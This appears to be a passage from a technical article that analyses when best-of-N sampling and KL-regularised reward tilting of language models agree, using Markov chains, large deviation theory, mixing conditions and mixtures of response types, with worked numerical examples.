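Control theorists use the same equation. *Latent Kullback Leibler Control for Continuous-State Systems using Probabilistic Graphical Models* (2014) describes a class of problems, due to Todorov, in which a controller incurs a cost both for the states a system visits and for the KL divergence from its uncontrolled behaviour. The main eigenvector then gives the "desirability" of each state, which is the exponential of minus its future cost, and the lowest possible average cost is −log λ. *Online Markov decision processes with Kullback-Leibler control cost* (2014) also constructs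 the optimal policy from this eigenvector. Setting the cost of a step to −β times its reward turns desirability into h. For a real language model, G is far too large to write down, so any method that uses h needs a learned estimate of h.

The eigenvalue also gives the divergence. Taking logarithms of the limiting step probabilities,

log( p(b | a) / P_ab ) = β r_ab + log h(b) − log h(a) − log λ.

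Averaging over the steps of the tilted chain gives the divergence per token on the left. On the right the two terms in h cancel, since in the long run a chain enters each state as often as it leaves it. The result is

δ = βs − log λ,

where s is the average reward per token. Balasundaram and Rameshwar also show that s is the derivative of log λ with respect to β. So λ as a function of β determines the whole trade-off between reward and divergence.

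### A two-state example

One example is a two-state chain that stays in its current state with probability 0.9 at each step. A step earns a reward of 1 if it ends in the rewarded state and 0 otherwise. The average reward under the reference model is 0.50, the same as for a fair coin, but the rewards come in runs that last 10 tokens on average.

With the unrewarded state first, the rows of G are (0.9, 0.1e^β) and (0.1, 0.9e^β). Solving for the largest eigenvalue and differentiating its logarithm gives

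λ = e^{β/2} [ 0.9 cosh(β/2) + √(0.01 + 0.81 sinh²(β/2)) ],

s = ½ + w / (2√(1 + w²)), with w = 9 sinh(β/2).

A budget of δ = 0.01 gives β ≈ 0.101, log λ ≈ 0.0616 and an average reward of 0.707. Independent tokens with the same budget reach only 0.571. Tilting the chain raises the probability of leaving the unrewarded state from 0.1 to 0.154 and lowers the probability of leaving the rewarded state from 0.1 to 0.064. The average rewarded run therefore lengthens from 10 tokens to about 16, and the average unrewarded run shortens from 10 to about 6.5.

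Most of this change comes from h. The immediate reward multiplies the odds of moving to the rewarded state by e^β ≈ 1.11, while h multiplies them by 1.48, because a response that enters the rewarded state will probably stay there for a while. In a chain with only two states, a stronger tilt on the immediate reward would produce the same odds, but in the example with words A and B, no tilt on the immediate reward could do so, however strong.

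Less future reward remains near the end of a response. With ten tokens left after the current one, the probability of leaving the unrewarded state is 0.149, and for the last token it is 0.109. The share of tilted responses in the rewarded state therefore drops from 0.71 in the middle to 0.62 at the last token. *Nonequilibrium Markov processes conditioned on large deviations* (2014) derives the same pattern for random processes in continuous time, where a tilted process follows fixed rules in the interior and different ones at its final moment. The ending does not get longer as the response does, so it does not affect limits per token. In this example it covers about 20 tokens, a large part of a 50-token answer.

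### Why best-of-N reaches the same average

For independent tokens, the rarity of a high average came from counting how often each symbol occurs. For a chain, the corresponding quantity is how often each transition occurs. Let θ_ab be the share of steps that go from a to b, and θ_a the share that leave a. The probability that the reference model produces transition frequencies near θ is about exp(−m J(θ)), with

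J(θ) = Σ_ab θ_ab log( (θ_ab / θ_a) / P_ab ).

This formula applies only when steps into each state are as frequent as steps out of it. The rate is infinite for any other frequencies, because the number of times a path enters a state and the number of times it leaves differ by at most one.

The reasoning is the same as in Sanov's theorem. A sequence with frequencies θ has probability about exp(m Σ θ_ab log P_ab), and there are about exp(−m Σ θ_ab log(θ_ab/θ_a)) such sequences. The number of possible frequency tables grows only as a power of m, so it does not affect the exponent.

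The average reward is Σ θ_ab r_ab, and its rate function J(s) is the smallest J(θ) among frequencies θ with average reward s. The limiting tilted chain attains this minimum, so J(s) = βs − log λ and J(s_δ) = δ, as before.

The argument about the best of exp(mδ) draws then carries over. Averages above s_δ are too rare for any draw to reach, and exponentially many draws come close to s_δ from below. The second claim requires J(s) < δ just below s_δ, which Balasundaram and Rameshwar prove by convexity. Since J(θ) is convex and the average reward is linear in θ, J(s) is also convex. It rises from zero at the reference average to δ at s_δ, so by convexity it is below δ in between.

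To finish the proof, they use the identity behind the closeness lemma. Divided by m, the divergence KL(π_N ‖ q_β) is the divergence of best-of-N from Q, minus β times its average reward, plus (1/m) log Z(β). These terms are respectively at most δ, close to −βs_δ and close to log λ. Hence the limit is at most

δ − βs_δ + log λ = 0,

and since a divergence cannot be negative, it is zero. The printed proof treats the first term as equal to δ when only an upper bound is available, but the upper bound is sufficient.

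As with independent tokens, the theorem holds only for budgets below a ceiling, a restriction the paper does not state. As β grows, the tilted chain's divergence per token approaches this ceiling, and the chain settles into the cycle of states with the highest average reward. In the two-state chain, the best cycle is to stay in the rewarded state forever, which gives a ceiling of log(1/0.9) ≈ 0.105 nats per token, compared with log 2 ≈ 0.69 for a fair coin.

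As in the result for independent tokens, the two distributions agree only after their divergence is divided by m, and only in the direction KL(π_N ‖ q_β).

### The reward that a small budget buys

Memory makes a large difference to the price of reward. A short calculation shows why, and it applies to any reference model and any reward. Let R be the total reward and V its variance under Q. For small β,

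log E_Q[exp(β(R − E_Q[R]))] ≈ β²V/2.

The derivative of the left side with respect to β is the gain in expected total reward under tilting, so the gain is about βV. The divergence is β times the gain minus the left side, or about β²V/2. Eliminating β gives

gain in total reward ≈ √(2 × V × KL).

In *Path-space information bounds for uncertainty quantification and sensitivity analysis of stochastic dynamics*, Dupuis, Katsoulakis and colleagues (2015) proved that, to leading order, this is also the upper limit for every distribution with the same divergence. Their bound does not require Gaussian tails, unlike Mroueh's inequality of the same form, but it contains an error term proportional to the divergence.

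Memory enters through V. Per token, the variance of a long sum approaches

v = C(0) + 2 Σ_k C(k),

where C(k) is the autocovariance of the rewards at distance k. A budget of δ then raises the average reward by about √(2vδ). Positive correlations increase v and make reward cheaper. Negative correlations reduce v and make reward more expensive.

In the two-state chain, the autocorrelation at distance k is 0.8^k, and the sum gives v = 2.25, nine times the value for a fair coin. The same divergence therefore allows three times the gain in reward, and the same gain requires a ninth of the divergence. If the chain instead switches states with probability 0.9, its autocorrelations alternate in sign and v falls to 0.028, a ninth of the coin's value.

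The table gives the average reward per token for each case, calculated from the exact formulas. The third column applies the small-budget rule to the chain that stays.

| Budget δ | Stays with probability 0.9 | Small-budget rule for that chain | Independent tokens | Switches with probability 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.567 | 0.567 | 0.522 | 0.507 |
| 0.01 | 0.707 | 0.712 | 0.571 | 0.524 |
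| 0.05 | 0.918 | 0.974 | 0.657 | 0.554 |
| 0.1 | 0.998 | 1.171 | 0.720 | 0.579 |

The rule is accurate to within about 2% of the gain at δ = 0.01, but by δ = 0.1 it predicts an average reward above 1, which is impossible. It fails at a smaller δ for the chain that stays than for independent tokens, because that chain needs less divergence to raise its reward and so gets close to its maximum at a smaller δ.

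The divergence needed to reach a fixed target varies even more. Reaching an average reward of 0.6 takes 0.0022 nats per token in the chain that stays, 0.020 for independent tokens and 0.153 in the chain that switches. In best-of-N with 1,000-token responses, producing one response with that average reward takes about 60 draws on average from the chain that stays, about 7 billion with independent tokens and more than 10⁶⁶ from the chain that switches. All three reference models have the same average reward and the same share of rewarded tokens, so this difference does not show up in single-token statistics.

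Short responses benefit less, because a correlation at distance k adds to the variance only if the response is longer than k tokens. For the chain that stays, the variance per token is 5.4 times a coin's at 10 tokens and 8.6 times at 100.

When the allowed divergence is small, dependence between tokens affects the trade-off only through correlations between rewards. A text can keep to one subject for pages and still have nearly uncorrelated rewards if the reward does not depend on the subject. A given gain in reward then requires nearly the same divergence as it would with independent tokens, however strong the dependence in the text.

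Memory has little effect on the undivided divergence between the two methods. The calculation for independent tokens carries over whenever the total reward under tilting is approximately Gaussian around its mean, and it gives

KL(π_N ‖ q_β) ≈ log(β × D × √(2π)) − 1 − γ,

where D is the standard deviation of total reward under the tilted distribution and γ ≈ 0.577. For small δ, the product βD is about √(2mδ), whatever the correlations. Positive correlation makes the rewards more spread out, but it also reduces the β needed to spend the budget, and the two effects cancel. At 10,000 tokens and δ = 0.01, the formula gives 1.9 nats for the chain that stays and 2.0 for independent tokens.

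### The results for a single token

Balasundaram and Rameshwar also studied single-token responses, for which the two methods agree exactly only if the reward follows the shifted exponential distribution described earlier. This condition is unrelated to memory, because a single token has no earlier tokens to depend on.

The condition involves only the distribution of the reward, so it can be applied to a whole response treated as a single very large token, but long responses cannot come close to satisfying it. It requires an exponential distribution with standard deviation (N−1)/β, which grows exponentially with m when N = exp(mδ). The standard deviation of a sum of m bounded scores grows at most in proportion to m. The two methods instead agree at large m because both concentrate on the same average reward.

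### Language models as Markov chains

Formally, the theorem's model of text covers real language models. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) shows that any model with a vocabulary of T tokens that predicts the next token from at most K previous ones is a finite Markov chain. The chain's states are the possible contexts, which number on the order of T^K. Contexts shorter than K tokens are transient, meaning the chain passes through them while the window fills up and never returns. The paper also proves that the chain has a unique stationary distribution, which does not depend on the prompt.

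OpenAI's GPT-3 has an estimated 10^9632 possible transitions. It was trained on about 5 × 10¹¹ tokens, so almost none of these transitions occurred in its training data. The fact that the number of transitions is finite gives little help in analyzing responses of ordinary length.

The rate function J(θ) describes transition frequencies, which are informative only if the response visits the same states many times. While the context window is filling, each new token makes the context longer, so no state can occur twice. A 1,000-token answer from a model with a larger window therefore visits about 1,000 different states once each. The theorem instead holds the set of states fixed and lets m go to infinity.

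The initial state raises a similar problem. Balasundaram and Rameshwar draw it from the stationary distribution, whereas a real response starts from its prompt. In a small chain the choice hardly matters, because it changes log-probabilities by at most log(1/π_min), where π_min is the probability of the rarest state, and dividing by m makes this constant negligible. But with about 10^9628 full-length contexts as states, this bound is at least 22,000 nats, while a budget of δ = 0.01 per token allows only 10 nats for a 1,000-token response.

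The time it takes the chain to forget its starting point may also be very long. Zekri and colleagues bound the difference between any n-step transition probability and its stationary value by

(1 − 2ε)^(⌊n/K⌋ − 1),

where ε is the smallest probability of getting from one full context to another in K steps. These probabilities add up to one over all contexts, so for GPT-3 the smallest is at most about 10^−9628. The bound then stays close to one until the text is more than 10^9600 tokens long. This is only an upper bound, and a real model may forget much faster. But it means that finiteness alone guarantees nothing at useful lengths.

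Zekri and colleagues found that forgetting can be slow even with few states. They trained a small model on sequences of zeros and ones with a window of three digits, which allows only 14 contexts. The chain reached its stationary distribution after about 300 steps at a sampling temperature of 1, and after 30 at temperature 2. At temperature 0.2, it had still not reached it after a million steps.

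In the two-state example, sampling at temperature 0.2 raises each next-token probability to the fifth power and rescales the results. The odds of staying in the current state rise from 9:1 to 59,049:1. About 98% of 1,000-token responses then never switch states, so their total reward is either 0 or 1,000. This chain meets every condition of the theorem, but the theorem describes its behaviour only for responses much longer than 59,000 tokens.

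The trade-off therefore depends on the length of the response relative to how long earlier tokens influence later ones, rather than on the number of states. Balasundaram and Rameshwar suggest future work on mixing conditions, which directly limit how long this influence lasts.

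## Unlimited memory that fades quickly

Many sources have no fixed limit on memory. One example is a hidden Markov model in which a text moves between two hidden topics, staying on its current topic with probability 0.9 at each step. Each token has a reward of 1 with probability 0.8 on one topic and 0.2 on the other. Every earlier token gives some evidence about the current topic, so the next token depends on the whole past, but tokens from long ago add almost no evidence.

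### What the agreement requires

Balasundaram and Rameshwar leave sources of this kind to future work, but their proof uses few facts about Markov chains. The following calculation, which is not a published theorem, identifies them. Let S = r(Y)/m be the average reward when Y is drawn from the reference model. The agreement between best-of-N and tilting follows if S stays within fixed bounds at every length and satisfies a large deviation principle with speed m and a convex rate function J.

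*Large Deviations and Applications* (Dembo and Zeitouni, 1991) defines a large deviation principle as a pair of bounds. Under the upper bound, averages in a closed set are at least as rare as the smallest J in that set implies. Under the lower bound, averages in an open set are at most as rare as the smallest J in that set implies. Let s_δ be the highest average with J(s) ≤ δ. Among exp(mδ) draws, the upper bound rules out averages clearly above s_δ, while the lower bound and convexity ensure that some draws come close to it. Because S is bounded, the expected average of the best draw therefore converges to s_δ.

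For the tilted distribution, the calculation uses Varadhan's lemma, which gives the growth rate of the normalising sum:

(1/m) log Z(β) → Λ(β) = max_s [βs − J(s)].

Averages near s contribute about exp(m(βs − J(s))) to Z(β), and for large m the largest exponent outweighs all the others.

The identity that proved the tilted distribution optimal also limits every other distribution. If q has a divergence of at most mδ, its expected average reward is at most

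(δ + (1/m) log Z(β)) / β for every β > 0.

As m grows, this limit becomes (δ + Λ(β))/β. This is the value of s at which the line βs − Λ(β), which has slope β and touches the curve J from below, reaches height δ. When J is convex, we can choose β so that the line touches J at s_δ, where J equals δ, and the limit is then s_δ. No distribution within the budget can therefore have an average reward above s_δ in the limit of large m.

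The tilted distribution has at least as much reward as best-of-N, which meets the same budget, so its average reward also converges to s_δ. By the closeness lemma, (1/m) KL(π_N ‖ q_β) is at most β times the difference between the two averages, which goes to zero.

This last step requires β to stay bounded, which it does if J takes a finite value greater than δ at some average above s_δ. This condition generalizes the ceiling on the budget for independent tokens and Markov chains.

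The argument does not require an additive reward or a source whose statistics stay the same along the response. It also works when J has corners or straight segments, but the tangent step can fail if J is not convex.

The two-topic source meets all the conditions because topic and token together form a Markov chain. To calculate its trade-off, we replace exp(βr) in the tilted matrix with its average on each topic. Allowing a divergence of 0.01 nats per token then raises the average reward from 0.50 to 0.637, compared with 0.571 for independent tokens and 0.707 for the two-state chain that stays with probability 0.9. The topics persist as long as the states of that chain, but the link between topic and reward is noisy, so the rewards are less correlated and the same increase in reward requires more divergence.

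### Why a smooth log-moment function is enough

For most sources we cannot count sequences to find J. The Gärtner–Ellis theorem starts instead from the log-moment function,

Λ_m(β) = (1/m) log E_Q[exp(β r(Y))],

which is simply (1/m) log Z(β). If Λ_m(β) converges for every real β to a finite, differentiable limit Λ(β), the average reward satisfies a large deviation principle with speed m and

J(s) = max_β [βs − Λ(β)].

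This J is always convex because it is a maximum of linear functions of s. A smooth limit therefore gives everything needed for the agreement except the bound on rewards.

Markov's inequality gives the principle's upper bound. For any β > 0, the probability that S is at least s is at most exp(−m(βs − Λ_m(β))), and choosing β to make this bound as small as possible gives J(s). The upper bound holds under much weaker conditions than the lower bound, according to the lecture notes *The Gärtner-Ellis Theorem*.

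The lower bound follows from the tilting argument for independent tokens, provided that the average reward under q_β converges to a single value. If Λ is differentiable at β, that value is Λ′(β). If Λ has a corner at β, its slope jumps from one value to another, and no tilt makes the averages between those values typical, so the argument gives no lower bound for them.

A derivative at β = 0 also ensures reward concentration, since it means that J is zero at only one point, Λ′(0).

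### How fast the influence must fade

The quantity α(k) that defined mixing is one of several measures of how quickly a source's memory fades. As before, A is an event about tokens up to some point, and B is an event about tokens at least k places later. The table gives three measures and conditions that guarantee a large deviation principle with a convex rate function for the average of bounded scores. All three results assume that the source has the same statistics throughout the sequence.

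| Measure | What it compares | Sufficient condition |
|---|---|---|
| α(k) | The difference between P(A and B) and P(A)P(B) | Falls faster than exp(−k(log k)^(1+η)) for some η > 0 |
| φ(k) | The difference between P(B given A) and P(B) | Falls faster than every exponential |
| ψ(k) | The ratio of P(A and B) to P(A)P(B) | The ratio stays above some positive constant at some distance k |

The results for φ and ψ come from Bryc (1992), in *On large deviations for uniformly strong mixing sequences*, and the result for α from Bryc and Dembo (1996), in *Large Deviations and Strong Mixing*.

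The conditions on α and φ are much stricter because these measures allow an additive error, whereas high rewards have exponentially small probabilities. Suppose each half of a response has a high reward with probability e^−50. If the halves were independent, both would have high rewards with probability e^−100. An α of e^−20 allows this joint probability to be as high as e^−50, which would halve the divergence needed to get high rewards in both halves. A φ of e^−20 allows about e^−70. A ratio between ½ and 2 keeps the joint probability within a factor of 2 of e^−100, and that factor makes no difference after taking logarithms and dividing by m.

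To control the additive error, Bryc and Dembo leave a gap of ℓ tokens between two stretches of the sequence. The error must be negligible even compared with probabilities as small as exp(−Cm), so they choose ℓ large enough that α(ℓ)e^ℓ ≤ exp(−Cm). When α falls only exponentially, the gap takes up a fixed share of the response, and the rewards of the tokens in it can change the average. Under the faster rate in the table, the gap is at most about m/(log m)^(1+η) tokens, a share that tends to zero. The gap is also small enough that the errors from joining longer and longer stretches have a finite sum, so the exponent per token converges.

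This proof adapts one in section 6.4 of the textbook *Large Deviations Techniques and Applications* (Dembo and Zeitouni, 1993). The textbook derives the principle from two "hypermixing" conditions on products of quantities from separated stretches. Bryc and Dembo show that one of them is enough when the scores are bounded.

### An exponential rate can fail

Bryc and Dembo also constructed a source with exponentially decaying φ whose average score has no large deviation principle. It is a Markov chain with a home state and infinitely many blocks, where block k is a line of 2 × 3^k states. The home state and the states in the first half of each block score 0, and those in the second half score 1.

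At each step the chain returns home with a fixed probability, here one half, and otherwise moves along its block. From the last state of a block it always returns home. The influence of the starting point therefore at least halves with every step. From home, the chain enters block k with probability proportional to exp(−3.77 × 3^k), so it enters long blocks extremely rarely.

An average near 1 requires the response to start near the beginning of a second half that is long enough to contain it. At response lengths 3, 9, 27 and so on, some block has a second half of exactly the right length. By our calculation, the probability of an average near 1 is then about exp(−5.2m). At lengths 6, 18, 54 and so on, the shortest block that can contain the response is longer than needed and therefore rarer, and the probability is about exp(−7.4m). The exponent per token alternates between these values as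 length grows, so no single rate function describes it.

This example removes one of the conditions for agreement, but it does not prove that best-of-N and tilting disagree. Exponents of 5 to 7 nats per token are also hundreds of times larger than a budget of 0.01.

The failure also depends on where the chain starts. Its first state is drawn from the stationary distribution, so it can begin in the middle of a long block. Bryc and Dembo prove that the same chain, started from a single fixed state, satisfies the principle with a convex rate function. A response to a fixed prompt is closer to starting from a fixed state.

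Rewards can concentrate even without a large deviation principle. Bryc and Smolenski (1993) proved in *On the Convergence of Averages of Mixing Sequences* that if scores are bounded and φ(k) goes to zero, however slowly, the probability that the average differs from its mean by more than a fixed amount falls exponentially with length. The average score in the example with blocks therefore concentrates, even though the divergence per token needed to reach a high average does not approach a limit as the text gets longer.

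They also describe a source in which the reverse happens. It satisfies a large deviation principle with a rate function of zero, but its averages do not converge exponentially fast. Reaching high averages in that source takes a divergence smaller than any fixed positive number of nats per token.

*Statistical Limit Theorems for Axiom A Diffeomorphisms* (2026) proves both exponentially decaying α and a full large deviation principle for a class of chaotic dynamical systems, so exponential mixing doesn't rule out such a principle. A decay rate for one measure of dependence also can't be used for another. According to the survey *Basic Properties of Strong Mixing Conditions. A Survey and Some Open Questions*, φ-mixing can hold at practically any rate in one direction of time and fail in the other.

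### Slow fading with a multiplicative bound

The condition on ψ does not require dependence to fade at any particular rate. In the two-topic source, the ratio of P(A and B) to P(A)P(B) lies between 1 − 0.8^k and 1 + 0.8^k. The lower bound is 0.2 at k = 1, so even adjacent tokens satisfy the condition. *Limit Theorems in Hidden Markov Models* (2011) uses the stronger assumption that this ratio approaches one exponentially fast.

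Much slower fading can also satisfy the condition. Let b_k be the most that the log-probability of the next token can change when the last k tokens stay the same and everything before them changes. Suppose the sum B = b₀ + b₁ + b₂ + … is finite. The entire past may differ for the first token of a continuation, so its log-probability changes by at most b₀. The second token follows one token that is the same in both cases, so its log-probability changes by at most b₁, and so on. Replacing the past therefore changes the probability of any continuation, however long, by at most a factor of e^B.

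If b_k = 1/(k+1)², for example, B is about 1.64 and the factor is about 5.2. The large deviation principle holds here even though influence decays only as a power of distance. The exponentially forgetting chain with blocks violates it. Bryc gives a similar example from statistical physics, in which pairs of symbols interact with a strength that depends on their distance. The condition holds if the sum of distance times strength is finite, for example when strength decays as the inverse cube of distance.

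The same factor limits the effect of the prompt, so the prompt does not change the per-token trade-off between reward and divergence as text length goes to infinity. At ordinary lengths, the effect may still be too large to ignore, as with the initial state of a Markov chain. For example, a prompt that asks for an answer in French can change the log-probability of an English answer by hundreds of nats.

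Some continuations may also be impossible immediately after certain texts, for instance if the sampling method discards improbable tokens. The ratio is then zero at short distances. Cuneo, Jakšić and colleagues (2017), in *Large Deviations and Fluctuation Theorem for Selectively Decoupled Measures on Shift Spaces*, allow for this with a weaker condition for finite vocabularies. For every passage u of t tokens and every later passage v, there must be a connecting passage x of at most τ_t tokens such that

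P(u x v) ≥ exp(−c_t) P(u) P(v),

where τ_t/t and c_t/t both go to zero. In language, the connecting passage might finish a sentence and change the subject. They prove the large deviation principle under this condition even for sources where the usual smoothness arguments fail.

The inequality also explains why J is convex. A response can have average reward s₁ in its first half and s₂ in its second, with a short connection between them. Such a response has probability at least about exp(−m(J(s₁) + J(s₂))/2), so J at the midpoint of s₁ and s₂ is at most the mean of J(s₁) and J(s₂).

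### A bound for responses of finite length

All these results describe limits and do not give the response length needed for them to apply. *Matrix-Decoupled Concentration for Autoregressive Sequences* (Li, 2026) proves a bound that holds at every length and for any pattern of dependence, using a matrix H of direct influences. For i < j, H_ij is the largest change in the distribution of token j that results from changing token i alone, with the other tokens before j fixed. The change is measured by total variation distance, the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any event. All other entries of H are zero.

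Let c_j be the most that the total reward can change when token j changes, and let c be the list of these values. Then

P(|r(Y) − E[r(Y)]| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−2t² / ‖(I − H)⁻¹c‖²),

where ‖·‖² is the sum of squared entries. The inverse matrix equals I + H + H² + …, which adds up direct influences, influences through one intermediate token, and so on.

The proof compares two responses that first differ at token k and pairs their later tokens so that the responses agree as often as possible. The probability of a mismatch at token j is at most the sum, over earlier tokens i, of H_ij times the probability of a mismatch at i. Solving these inequalities shows that token k can change the expected total reward by at most the kth entry of (I − H)⁻¹c. Hoeffding's lemma, a standard result for bounded variables, then gives the tail bound.

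The two-state chain that stays with probability 0.9 provides a test. Changing the current state changes the probability of each next state by 0.8, so H has entries of 0.8 between neighbouring tokens and zeros elsewhere. Each token earns 0 or 1, so every c_j is 1. An entry of (I − H)⁻¹c is then at most 1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + … = 5, and

‖(I − H)⁻¹c‖² ≤ 25m.

For 1,000 tokens, Li's bound on the probability that the average reward differs from its mean by at least 0.1 is 0.89, while the true probability is about 0.03. For independent tokens, H is zero and the bound is 4 × 10⁻⁹. The bound depends correctly on length, but in this example it uses a variance per token of 6.25, while the true value approaches 2.25.

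The bound also limits what alignment can achieve. Li's proof shows that the total reward has tails no heavier than those of a Gaussian with variance ‖(I − H)⁻¹c‖²/4. Combining this with Mroueh's inequality shows that no method can raise the expected total reward by more than

‖(I − H)⁻¹c‖ × √(KL/2).

In the two-state chain, a budget of 0.01 nats per token can therefore add at most 0.35 to the average reward. Tilting adds 0.21.

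### When the total influence stays below one

To apply the theorem to language models, Li adds the condition that the total direct influence on any token, Σ_i H_ij, is at most some constant below 1. Li argues that this condition fits sliding-window attention, where a token depends directly on only a fixed number of recent tokens, and contractive recurrent models, where each update shrinks differences in the internal state.

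A window limits the number of influences but not their total. Li's numerical example has a window of 5 tokens and a total influence of 0.8. With a window of 4,096 tokens, the average influence would have to be below 0.00025 to meet the condition. In ordinary English, a single neighbouring token can have an influence close to 1, since "Angeles" is often almost certain after "Los" but not after "New". Sliding-window models can therefore meet the condition, but their architecture does not guarantee it.

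There is even less reason to expect a small total with full attention. If a model can copy a word from anywhere in its context, almost any earlier token can determine the next one in some context. Each entry of H is the largest effect over all contexts, however unusual, so many entries could be close to 1. If every entry above the diagonal were 1, the entries of (I − H)⁻¹c would double with each additional token, and the bound would be useless for all but the shortest responses. Li suggests averaging influence over the histories a model actually produces, which could give much smaller values, but leaves this to future work.

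Li uses the limit on total influence for rewards that depend only on the last token. An additive reward also requires a limit on each token's total influence on later tokens. If H_ij is at most h_{j−i} and the sum of h over all distances is at most 0.8, both limits hold and the bound is the same as for the two-state chain.

Suppose instead that the first token changes the distribution of every later token by 0.8 and no other token has any influence. The total influence on each token is at most 0.8, so Li's condition holds, but ‖(I − H)⁻¹c‖² grows like 0.64m². As the response gets longer, the bound on the probability that the average differs from its mean by at least ε approaches 2 exp(−3.1ε²) instead of zero. A better bound would not change this, because the average itself can stay far from its mean. If later tokens earn a reward with probability 0.9 after one first token and 0.1 after another,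 the average reward of a long response is close to either 0.9 or 0.1, and almost never close to the mean.

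## An early choice that governs the whole response

When the first token determines how often later tokens earn rewards, alignment can raise the average reward with little divergence from the original model by changing only that token. Real responses can also depend on an early choice, such as a language, a stance or a way of solving a problem. A simple model of this is a source that draws a hidden type with fixed probabilities, then draws each token independently from that type's distribution. For such a source, the difference between best-of-N and the tilted distribution can grow in proportion to the response's length.

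The theorem for Markov chains does not cover this case, because Balasundaram and Rameshwar assume an irreducible chain, and a chain with permanent types, such as English and French, is not irreducible. Permanent types also rule out mixing.

### The lower of two rate functions

Suppose the source chooses between two types with equal probability. Token rewards are Gaussian, with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5 in the steady type, and mean −0.5 and standard deviation 1.5 in the risky type. The rate functions of the two types are

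J₁(s) = 2s² (steady) and J₂(s) = (s + 0.5)²/4.5 (risky).

The probability of an average reward near s is then about

½ exp(−m J₁(s)) + ½ exp(−m J₂(s)).

For large m the larger term outweighs the other, a rule that Burenev and colleagues call the Laplace principle. The factors of ½ disappear after taking logarithms and dividing by m, so

J(s) = min(J₁(s), J₂(s)).

Han derives this formula for any mixture of two memoryless Gaussian sources in *An Information-Spectrum Approach to Large Deviation Theorems* and notes that the result need not be convex. Here J follows the steady curve for s between −0.125 and 0.25 and the risky curve elsewhere. J is not convex, because its slope drops from 1 to 1/3 at s = 0.25 and the slope of a convex function never decreases.

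The connecting passage that makes J convex when memory fades quickly cannot exist here, because both halves of a response have the same type.

J is also zero at two points, 0 and −0.5. Half of the reference model's responses have an average reward per token near 0 and the other half near −0.5, so the average does not concentrate even before alignment. Removing the risky responses adds only log 2 ≈ 0.69 nats of divergence, whatever the length, and raises the expected average from −0.25 to 0. Over 1,000 tokens, the expected total reward rises by 250. If the token rewards were independent Gaussians with the same overall variance per token, 0.69 nats could raise it by at most about 43.

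### What each method earns

Among N = exp(mδ) draws, the best steady response has an average near the point where J₁(s) = δ, and the best risky response near the point where J₂(s) = δ. These averages are

0.5√(2δ) for the steady type and −0.5 + 1.5√(2δ) for the risky type.

Best-of-N returns the better of the two, so its reward follows the higher curve. The curves cross at a budget of δ = 0.125, where both equal 0.25. Best-of-N returns steady responses below that budget and risky ones above it.

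For the tilted distribution, the log-moment function is the higher of the two types' functions:

Λ(β) = max(β²/8, −β/2 + 9β²/8).

The two are equal at β = 0.5. At that value, tilting gives steady responses an average reward of 0.125 at a divergence of 0.03125 nats per token, and risky responses an average reward of 0.625 at 0.28125 nats per token. A weaker tilt selects the steady type, and a stronger one selects the risky type.

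For a budget between these two divergences, the constrained optimum mixes the types. This is possible because KL divergence is an average over responses, so some responses can use much more than the budget if others use less. At δ = 0.125 the optimum is 62.5% steady and 37.5% risky. Its divergence is

0.625 × 0.03125 + 0.375 × 0.28125 = 0.125 nats per token,

plus about 0.03 nats for the whole response because the types no longer have equal probability. Its average reward is 0.3125, compared with 0.25 for best-of-N.

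The constrained optimum follows the concave envelope of the best-of-N curve, which is the lowest concave curve that is nowhere below it. Here the envelope replaces the dip around the crossing with the straight line s = 0.125 + 2(δ − 0.03125). At δ = 0.125 and β = 0.5, the earlier upper bound on reward, (δ + Λ(β))/β, equals 0.3125, so no distribution within the budget can do better for long responses.

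The closeness lemma of Yang and colleagues bounds the divergence between the methods by β times the difference in reward. In this example the bound is exact in the limit, because Gaussian rewards have no ties and best-of-N uses all but one nat of its budget. Therefore, at δ = 0.125,

(1/m) KL(π_N ‖ q_β) → 0.5 × (0.3125 − 0.25) = 0.03125.

The table gives the calculated limits for several budgets.

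| Budget δ | Best-of-N reward | Optimal reward | Risky share of the optimum | KL(π_N ‖ q_β) per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.020 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0% | 0 |
| 0.080 | 0.200 | 0.223 | 20% | 0.011 |
| 0.125 | 0.250 | 0.313 | 38% | 0.031 |
| 0.180 | 0.400 | 0.423 | 60% | 0.011 |
| 0.320 | 0.700 | 0.700 | 100% | 0 |

The disagreement is largest where the curves cross and disappears outside the range 0.031 to 0.281. At δ = 0.125, the undivided divergence is about 32 nats for 1,000 tokens and 314 nats for 10,000. With a single Gaussian type and the same budget, it would be about 2 nats for 1,000 tokens.

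### Two peaks in the tilted reward

Under the tilted distribution at δ = 0.125, about five responses in eight have an average reward near 0.125 and the other three near 0.625. At 1,000 tokens the two peaks have standard deviations of 0.016 and 0.047, so almost no response is near the overall mean of 0.3125. Best-of-N has a lower mean reward, but nearly all its responses average close to 0.25. Anyone who wants consistent quality might prefer it, even though it is further from the optimum.

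The tilt strength β is also a poor control near 0.5. For 1,000-token responses, raising β from 0.49 to 0.51 increases the share of risky responses from 0.7% to 99.4%, and the average reward from 0.13 to 0.64. The initial probabilities of the types hardly affect where this switch occurs. If only one reference response in 1,000 were risky, it would occur at β ≈ 0.513.

Many training methods fix a penalty on divergence instead of a budget. At β = 0.5 the penalty is 2 units of reward per nat, so the steady solution scores 0.125 − 2 × 0.03125 = 0.0625 per token, and the risky one scores the same, 0.625 − 2 × 0.28125 = 0.0625. For long responses, the two solutions and all their mixtures score nearly the same under this objective, whereas a fixed budget determines the proportions of the mixture.

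### Drawing the number of samples at random

Best-of-N can reach the optimum if N is random. At δ = 0.125, we choose

- N = exp(0.03125m) with probability 0.625, and
- N = exp(0.28125m) with probability 0.375.

The smaller sample returns steady responses with an average near 0.125, and the larger one returns risky responses with an average near 0.625, so the mixture's expected average is 0.3125. KL divergence is convex, so the mixture's divergence is at most the average of the two divergences, which is within the budget. The closeness lemma then implies that the divergence per token from the tilted distribution goes to zero.

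This procedure uses the same divergence as best-of-N with a fixed N, but far more samples. For 100 tokens, the fixed N is about 268,000, while the random N is either 23 or 1.6 trillion, with a mean of about 600 billion. Any method that returns one of its own draws from the reference model has this problem, because returning risky responses near 0.625 with probability 0.375 requires at least about 0.375 exp(0.281m) draws on average.

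*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) also randomises N, in a method called Best-of-Poisson. When rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, its divergence exceeds that of the tilted distribution with the same expected reward by at most 0.007 nats. It works because averaging uᴺ over a Poisson-distributed N gives an exponential function of u, much like a tilt. However, a Poisson number with a large mean is almost always close to that mean, so the method would not produce the two very different sample sizes that the example needs.

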